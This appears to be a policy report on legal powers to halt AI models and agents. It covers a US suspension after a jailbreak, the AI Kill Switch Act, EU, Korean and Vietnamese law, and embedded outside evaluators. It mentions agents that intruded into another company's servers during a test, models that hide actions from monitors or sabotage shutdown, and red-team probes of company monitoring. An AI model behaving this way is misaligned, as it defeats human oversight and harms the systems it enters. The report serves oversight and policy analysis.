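By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first item, whatever its score on the others. A scale like this could have given the two sides something specific to argue about on 12 June. Someone other than the company would still need to do the scoring, because a provider has a reason to grade jailbreaks of its own models leniently.

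Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Perez sees the staged return more favourably, as an orderly, evidence-based reopening, which existing provisions on stopping AI barely address.

### What happened to agents that used the models

Anthropic's other models kept working. From 9:59 p.m., a program that called Fable 5 received an error message recommending Opus 4.8 instead, according to Willison's log. An agent's next step depended on its harness. Some harnesses stop at such an error, even mid-task, while others retry until someone intervenes or switch to another model and continue.

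If the heating supplier's agent had been merging duplicate customer records with Fable 5 that evening, the cut-off could have come halfway through a merge and left a customer with no order history. Anthropic could not have waited for a safer moment, because it does not know which steps in a customer's work are dangerous to interrupt. If the supplier's harness had switched to Opus 4.8, the merge would have continued with a model that nobody had tried on this task.

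Customers had some warning. Willison had read Anthropic's announcement and still had access at 9:01 p.m., so anyone who saw it when he did had at least 58 minutes to finish or pause a run. But it was a Friday night, when few firms have someone reading a supplier's announcements. A provider could warn the harness directly that it will stop serving the model in an hour, and the harness could then finish the current step and save its place. The order did not require this, and an authority that believed attackers were already using the model would not want to give them another hour of access.

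Halting a model would do the most harm to firms with only one supplier. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says that smaller businesses are more likely to depend on the same few models. He recommends that firms list the models that each of their processes uses. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises them to have alternatives ready.

### Export law as a halt power

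The government has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These let the department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, as it has done to block sales of advanced chips to China. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain how the order could cover Anthropic's own staff.

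It is much less clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such use. Zvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic could plausibly have won in court but was in no position to sue.

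The government lacked a more specific source of authority. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. According to Perez, it does not specify who may order a halt, and it states that it does not authorize mandatory approval of new models. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent order on cybersecurity, but that complaint gave them no power to stop anything.

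### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would authorize the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, to order a halt.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

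The revenue test may have an accidental gap. If the $500 million must come from a single system, the law would not cover a model released in June 2026 when it was newest and least understood, because it would have earned nothing in 2025. CISA could close the gap by counting the revenue from all of a company's large models together.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical means to do four things: stop the model from producing answers, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill defines a covered incident as any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

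- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

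Only one of these requires any damage, which lets the department act early but also makes the definition very broad. Under a literal reading, an agent that hides a minor mistake from a monitor has caused a covered incident. Models do this often enough that a large provider might have to report many such cases a year.

Once DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, it may order the company to take proportionate action. The company must comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify affected users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. DHS must then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

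The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. CISA must consider requiring companies to be able to take these measures, but it can decide not to. The bill would be better if it made this ability compulsory, because DHS can order a partial halt quickly only if the company has already built the means to carry it out.

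A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The department has five days to answer, and no answer within that time counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The text does not seem to require the company to wait for the department's answer before going to court, a wait that could leave it shut down for a week before any judge saw the case.

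Penalties for most violations go up to $2 million a day, and for violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The smallest covered company would earn about $1.4 million a day from its models:

*$500 million ÷ 365 days ≈ $1.37 million a day*

Each day of defiance could cost that company almost 15 days' revenue. A company a hundred times larger would risk only about 15% of one day's revenue, so a maximum penalty based on revenue would deter large providers better.

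The bill does not specify what a company must show to get an order lifted, and an order has no expiry date. By contrast, California's motor vehicle department must lift a driverless taxi company's suspension once the company satisfies the department that the problem is solved.

### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

Lieu and Moran apparently drafted the bill with dangers other than the Hugging Face intrusion in mind, and it is poorly suited to that one. The text that Lieu released is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public. The bill is still widely linked to the intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced.

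OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". One could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define other structured testing, and OpenAI could reply that the whole run was part of a test.

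Another difficulty is that the bill might have applied to only some of the agents in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill is aimed at systems offered to third parties. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone.

Even without these gaps, the reporting period would have been too long. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. If the period had instead started with the security alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got in. DHS can act before it receives a report, but until 20 July nobody could have told it which company to send an order to.

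The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because companies test models by provoking dangerous behaviour and would do less of this testing if every success led to a federal report. Congress could keep that protection and close the gap by ending the exclusion whenever a system being tested gains access to computers whose owner has not agreed to take part. It could also require a first notice within a day or so and allow 15 days for the details.

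The June suspension would probably fall outside the bill too. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards themselves, and the model did not resist a shutdown, conceal anything or, as far as anyone has reported, pursue a goal of its own. But the bill does not change export controls, so the government could repeat the June order without meeting any of the new conditions.

### The other proposals and where they stood in December 2026

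Two bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. The bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require developers to equip their systems with a way for people to shut them down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September. ITPro reports that Tom Kean Jr, also a Republican, introduced the House bill eight days later.

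The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced on 15 September, focuses more on individual agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Standards do not oblige anyone to halt an agent, but with a reliable way to identify an agent's operator, Hugging Face would have known whom to call. H.R. 9917 would not have provided that information.

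In September, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill that Semafor described as the only one with a realistic chance before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so it is unclear whether it would cover an ordinary agent that damages a company's records.

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which he or another member would have to reintroduce it. His chances of passing it may be better then, because the Democrats won both chambers in November and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran is to co-chair a new AI safety caucus.

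The White House is harder to predict. During the June dispute, an official told Axios that the administration's first priority was innovation and that its hands had been tied. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, though Giella notes that AI is one of the few subjects the parties often agree on.

Perez finds that existing state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. They are therefore not a substitute. California's executive order of 18 September 2026 is unlikely to change that by itself, because a governor's order mainly directs state agencies, and a new duty on private companies normally needs a statute.

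Anthropic accepts in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein recounts that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided that it relied on an outside assessment and included protection against political favouritism. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI supports H.R. 9917 for a simpler reason. He argues in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that the companies can shut down their most powerful systems at all.

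Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion is misguided, because AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July incident only partly supports him, because OpenAI's agents did take over other people's computers. But the company could still stop them, and better monitoring would have helped it more than another switch.

### Objections to a government power to halt

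Barlet warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt many businesses overnight and do economic harm if the government uses the power too readily or without clear standards. The June suspension showed that this danger is real. The bill addresses it by requiring proportionate orders and notices to users, and by requiring CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. A hospital or bank would still need a replacement model that its staff had already tested. An order cannot supply one, so the deploying firm would have to prepare for a halt itself, even one that turned out to be wrongful. Like Rule 15c3-5, the US rule on brokers' controls, the bill does not specify who should pay for the firm's losses.

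Political misuse is harder to guard against. The June order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, though an official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. A person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Later that month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, complying under protest, according to Perez.

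None of this proves that officials acted in bad faith, and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a better attitude from Anthropic. No company can comply with that standard, because officials can always decide that its attitude still falls short.

A statute could make such abuse harder by requiring published reasons and evidence that a court can test. H.R. 9917 includes a report to Congress and judicial review, which the June letter did not offer. But the bill's definition of an incident is loose, the department reviews its own orders first, and information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information laws. If orders expired after, say, seven days unless a judge extended them, a bad order would do less harm and the department could still act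 within hours. Even Zvi, who concluded that there had been no real jailbreak, thinks the White House needs the power to demand that a model go offline and deserves some deference in an emergency.

Other critics regard the switch itself as the danger, as in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since an attacker who gained control of a provider's shutdown system could cut off every customer at once. However, Anthropic already had the means to withdraw its models in June, so the bill would not create this weakness. Under the bill, DHS sends an order that the company's own staff carry out, and the department gets no direct connection to the company's computers. Staff would need a reliable way to check that an order was genuine. A company could also require two people to approve a worldwide shutdown but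 only one to suspend an account.

Withdrawing a model to stop one agent also cuts off everyone else who uses the model. That would be a disproportionate way for DHS to stop the heating supplier's agent from overwriting landlords' addresses. The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend a single account, which would allow a much narrower halt. However, the department would have to know which account to name, and the suspension would stop any of the supplier's other agents that shared the account. The supplier can stop just the one run, but many firms have not prepared to do this. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. For an ordinary agent that goes wrong overnight, a federal rule requiring deploying firms to build and test such a control would probably prevent more harm than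 a power to withdraw the model.

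## The EU AI Act and the laws of Korea and Vietnam

The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to have a stop button, but the firm using the system decides whether to press it, and no public authority has the right to do so. Authorities can make a company correct or withdraw a system or model, usually after an investigation. Korea and Vietnam have given their agencies more direct powers over running systems, like those the AI Kill Switch Act would create in the United States.

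### Whom each provision binds

The Act regulates AI systems separately from general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can perform many different tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two sets of duties, one for the model provider and one for the system provider, the company that turns the model into an agent and markets it. The firm that uses the agent, called the deployer, has its own duties. Most of the halting provisions cover only high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire.

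| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | System provider | Must give the people overseeing a high-risk system a way to stop it in a safe state |
| 20(1) | System provider | Must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that it has reason to think breaks the Act |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Must monitor a high-risk system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that normal use may be dangerous |
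| 79 | National authority | Must make the company correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the Act, and step in if the company does not |
| 82 | National authority | Must require measures against a high-risk system that obeys the Act but is still a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| 83 | National authority | Must restrict or recall a high-risk system if formal defects, such as missing documentation, persist |
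| 93(1)(c) | European Commission | May request that a model provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |

The national powers extend beyond sales to agents already in use because, as Perez notes, the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system's use. He finds only one link between these powers and the stop button. The provider must document how people can oversee the system, and missing documentation is a formal defect under article 83. An authority can therefore restrict an agent if its stop button is undocumented, but it cannot use the button.

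Formally, the Commission can only request that a model's provider act, but under article 101 it can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because this power applies to the model, it is too broad for a fault in one firm's agent.

Model providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks to society are unacceptable, but each company judges the risks of its own model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. They find nothing in the code about model-level emergency stops.

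### What applies now and what has to wait

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities for making compliance harder than expected. Three dates now matter:

- **2 August 2026.** The rest of the Act began to apply generally, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). This includes the national authorities' powers and the Commission's power over models.
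- **2 December 2027.** The high-risk duties begin for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).
- **2 August 2028.** The high-risk duties begin for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The AI Act does not require recruitment agents to have a stop button, or deployers to suspend them, until December 2027. National authorities already have their powers but probably have little to enforce against such an agent, because most of the duties that cover it do not yet apply. A grace period in article 111(2) also exempts many systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

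### When an agent counts as high-risk

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act only if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws, or is intended for one of the eight areas in Annex III. Working unsupervised or using a powerful model does not by itself make an agent high-risk. Providers of some advanced models have extra duties because the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but those duties do not make every agent built on the models high-risk.

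Nannini and colleagues classify common agents under the Act. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk. One that answers customers' questions and processes refunds normally has only transparency duties, but it becomes high-risk if it contributes to decisions on credit or insurance. Coding agents also fall mainly under the transparency rules. On this reading, the Act would not require a stop button for either the agent that deleted PocketOS's database or the one that overwrote the landlords' addresses. The categories depend on an agent's purpose, but an agent with a harmless purpose can still have permission to delete all of a company's data.

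A general office agent is harder to classify because its users may give it almost any task. The system's provider first assesses whether it is high-risk, and a national authority can challenge a claim that it is not. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert-led study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be classified conclusively. They give the example of an agent that trains a company's staff, which may or may not count as vocational education. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

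### A recruitment agent that misreads German grades

Suppose that in January 2028, a logistics firm in Hamburg uses a new recruitment agent that a Berlin software company built on an American model. The agent reads 400 applications each working day and emails the rejections itself. In Germany, 1.0 is the best university grade and 4.0 the lowest pass, while in the United States 4.0 is usually the best grade average. After an update, the agent starts reading German grades on the American scale and wrongly rejects 60 good applicants a day.

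**The recruiter overseeing the agent** may stop it at once, without asking any authority. She first has to notice the problem.

The Hamburg firm must suspend the agent once it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the software company and the German authority without undue delay. If the agent misread grades in a way that favoured applicants who had studied abroad, it might be discriminating, and the firm would have a weak argument that the error was only a mistake.

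**The Berlin software company** must act immediately if it has reason to think the agent breaks the Act, for example because the agent is no longer accurate enough. The company can disable the agent for all its customers, who may have the same problem.

**The American model provider** falls under the Act because the Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The provider could cut off the software company's access, but these rejections alone would not oblige it to.

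**The German authority** has to evaluate the agent first, and the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation. If it finds a breach, it must set a deadline for correcting, withdrawing or recalling the agent. The deadline may be short but cannot exceed 15 working days. If the firm did not suspend the agent and the software company used the full period, the delay after the evaluation alone would cost:

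*60 wrong rejections a day × 15 working days = 900 wrong rejections*

The authority imposes its own ban or recall only if the company fails to act adequately. Gardhouse and colleagues add that EU product rules sometimes let authorities ask other companies to block the connection customers use to reach an AI system. That would stop the agent from outside, but an authority would still need grounds to intervene. No government official can order the agent to stop on the first morning merely because the rejections look wrong.

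The first person with good evidence might be an applicant with a grade of 1.1. The firm must tell her that it used a high-risk system, and she may ask the firm to explain the system's role in the decision. She can also complain to the authority, but the authority only has to take her complaint into account.

#### If one company supplies both the agent and the model

If the American company also sold the agent, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises advanced AI, would be responsible for it instead of the German authority. The European Union gave the office this exclusive role in the Omnibus, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and border control, but not for recruitment. The role began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

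The German authority could send the AI Office a reasoned request to intervene. The office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. That is about 85 working days, enough time for about 5,100 wrong rejections. The office could act sooner, on its own initiative or after a complaint. But it must send the company its preliminary findings before formally finding a breach, and it must notify the national authority before ordering a withdrawal.

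The Hamburg firm would remain under German supervision, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. The German authority could still pursue the firm for failing to suspend the agent. This is probably the faster public route, but it would stop the agent at only one customer.

The AI Office has strong powers to collect evidence. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and preserve data, and impose daily penalties if the company refuses. These powers are less useful for halting an agent within hours. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the office also had only about 125 staff in late 2025, many of whom worked on other subjects.

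#### If the firm adapts a general agent

The Hamburg firm might instead buy a general office agent and set it to screen applicants. By changing the agent's purpose, the firm would become the system's provider under article 25 and take on the duty to supply a working way to stop it. The original seller would no longer count as the provider of that system, even if it still ran the agent on its own servers. Perez criticises this rule because it can move the duty to act to a party less able to stop the system.

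He also objects that the Act specifies whom each party must inform but not the order in which they should act. Nobody has to confirm that the agent has stopped. In Hamburg, the recruiter and the software company might each assume that the other had disabled the agent.

### Blame without control

If the recruiter misses the error, her employer may hold her responsible because she was assigned to oversee the agent. Spending three minutes on each of the day's 400 applications would take her 20 hours, and a rejection marked "grade below requirement" looks correct unless she opens the certificate. Critics of human oversight argue that a person in her position takes the blame for a system she cannot really control.

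Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar argument about companies. They think article 14 wrongly assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that somebody can always halt or reverse its actions. The system provider must design the agent for oversight but may lack detailed information about the model. The provider must also tell the deployer how to oversee the agent, but the Act does not clearly require the deployer to adopt those measures. Each company can therefore have a formal duty but lack the practical tools to fulfil it.

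Perez points out a related weakness in article 26(5). The deployer monitors the agent using the provider's instructions, and must suspend it if it proves dangerous even when used as instructed. If the instructions don't mention grading scales, the Hamburg firm has to discover that danger on its own.

The Act gives the recruiter some protection because its duties fall on the companies, and the firm must choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Her employer can still blame her, but if she never received the training, she can point to that requirement.

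The criticism is strongest for agents that act faster than anyone can read. A recruitment agent can usually wait, so the firm could hold every rejection for two days and send the recruiter a daily summary. If the share of applicants with top grades who were rejected jumped from 10% to 90%, she would see it in the summary without opening any applications, and she could stop the agent before the emails went out. A firm that has not given her a delay and a summary like these should not expect her to catch the error.

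### Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's power to suspend

Korea has allowed agencies to demand an emergency shutdown since 2020, under article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. In Perez's view, it divides responsibility for stopping AI more completely than any other national instrument he examined.

| | Korea, article 60 | Vietnam, article 12 |
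|---|---|---|
| Who may demand a halt | The head of any central government agency | The competent state agencies |
| When | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | When necessary, after a serious incident |
| What the company must do | Comply, unless it has good cause not to | Suspend or recall the system, or have it reassessed, as the agency requires |
| Duties without a demand | None to shut down | Promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority |

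If an agent in a hospital started setting dangerously high doses on infusion pumps, a Korean agency could demand a shutdown before anyone was hurt, without first proving that the company had broken a rule. A Vietnamese agency acting under article 12 would need a serious incident first, but it would not have to wait for the company to fail to respond. The EU's article 79 procedure normally requires an evaluation and a chance for the company to correct the fault. But the Korean power would not apply to the Hamburg agent, because a wrongful rejection does not threaten anyone's life or body.

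The main weakness of Korea's law is that it does not require companies to build the shutdown function. The science minister may only recommend it. A company that never built one might claim good cause for not complying. Perez's study of reported AI incidents suggests that this gap matters. He found 35 incidents involving agentic systems, including vehicles and robots, where a halt was possible but absent. The technical means was missing in 30 of them and the legal authority in five. The sample is small, however, and two language models did most of the coding.

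Perez also doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it belongs to every central agency and no particular body has to prepare to use it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not solve this problem. Under that law, the science minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation, and emergency shutdown appears only in a provision on research funding.

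Vietnam has a broader power over older systems, but only temporarily. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority may have them suspended or shut down under article 35 if it finds a risk of serious harm, even without an incident. The power would therefore lapse in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for the rest. After that, an agency that foresaw a danger would apparently have to wait for a serious incident before using article 12. Vietnam could avoid this by making the temporary power permanent.

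### Seven of forty instruments

Perez compared forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found binding provisions on stopping AI in only seven. Three of those apply to AI systems in operation: the EU AI Act, Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law. Only private parties may use the EU provision to stop a running system, so Korea and Vietnam are the only places in his survey where a public authority has direct power over one.

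The other four target a service or its use. Two are Chinese, one on generative AI and one on chatbots that imitate people, and both let regulators order a provider to suspend its service. The third is Korea's newer AI law. The fourth is California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content.

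Perez counts a provision if it lets someone order the interruption of a system or service, or requires someone to interrupt it or make interruption possible. An order to end a violation counts if obeying it may mean ceasing to provide the system. He does not count duties to report or assess a risk. He includes enacted laws that are not yet in force but leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so California's power to suspend a driverless taxi company is not among the seven.

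The total of forty makes such provisions look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a halt. Counting them as one would reduce the total to 28 and raise the share with a binding provision from 17.5% to 25%. The total also includes company policies and voluntary standards, which nobody would expect to create a binding public power. The count of three is more informative because it does not depend on how many weak instruments are in the sample.

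Perez also leaves out measures against a single user, such as a Chinese rule that lets a provider suspend someone who misuses its service. That is reasonable in a survey of powers over whole systems, but it excludes one of the narrowest ways to halt an AI agent, which is to suspend a single customer's account.

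## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to much of what its own risk staff can see. The researchers can publish their findings without Anthropic's permission, but no published term lets them halt a model or an agent run. A month later, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations, including METR. Both companies acted voluntarily, so the evaluators' rights depend on agreements with the companies they examine.

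### Amodei's proposal

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on every company developing the most advanced models to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he saw the attack on Hugging Face as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to hijack computers across the entire internet. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and evaluators to confirm that they were doing so.

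These embedded evaluators would report incidents, help assess models and how companies train them, and verify that companies keep their safety commitments. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, says they can check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". An outsider who only tests a finished model cannot check at that level, and would never have learned, for example, that OpenAI's on-call staff saw the agents' messages in June and let the run continue.

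Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The essay does not propose giving evaluators the power to stop anything. Perez objects that proposals to pace development leave open how anyone would stop a system that is already running. Amodei cites the precedent of supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can give the bank orders. METR is a nonprofit and has no such authority over Anthropic.

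### Who the evaluators are and what they may publish

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of what OpenAI and its assessors announced on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
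|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests, at an early stage | Less than METR |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports, with redactions |
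| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No terms reported |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR does not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding customer data protects customers' privacy but presumably also prevents METR from following a customer's agent. If the heating supplier's agent ran on Claude, METR's researchers could learn how Anthropic monitors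 such agents without seeing the wrong addresses.

Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. This right matters because Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, to protect trade secrets. Readers will at least know that something is missing and whether METR thinks Anthropic had a good reason to remove it.

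METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Anthropic did not have to change anything in response, but the review gave customers and officials a reason to trust that section less.

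OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

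Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Zvi welcomes the four assessments but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondering why they had to, given Altman's public promise.

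OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is far more access than outside testers normally get, but it falls well short of what Altman promised in September.

### Who pays them and who can remove them

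Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it was negotiating with would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR can probably afford this, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 (*Updates*, METR's list of its publications).

Accenture is a less independent choice. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet. Goodfire's relationship with its host is also complicated, because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to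 a report in The Information recounted by Zvi. News coverage of OpenAI's agreements does not establish who pays the four assessors.

No published term protects an evaluator from removal either. Each company chose its evaluators and controls their accounts and passes, so it could presumably end an arrangement by cancelling that access. METR could make its removal public, which would embarrass Anthropic, but a short assessment like Transluce's can expire without renewal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access, which would be part of a remedy.

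### Outside checks of the companies' monitoring

Before any of these agreements, METR tested whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving agent on Anthropic's systems. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the company's internal monitoring and security, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report in the spring and published more detailed findings in May (METR, 2026).

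METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

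These checks can make a later halt more likely, since nobody will stop a run that the monitoring has missed. But in both exercises the evaluators only tested the monitoring and reported what they found; they did not respond to its alerts and had no power to act on them. The two nonprofits had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published.

### Auditors under the White House Accord and state bills

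The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

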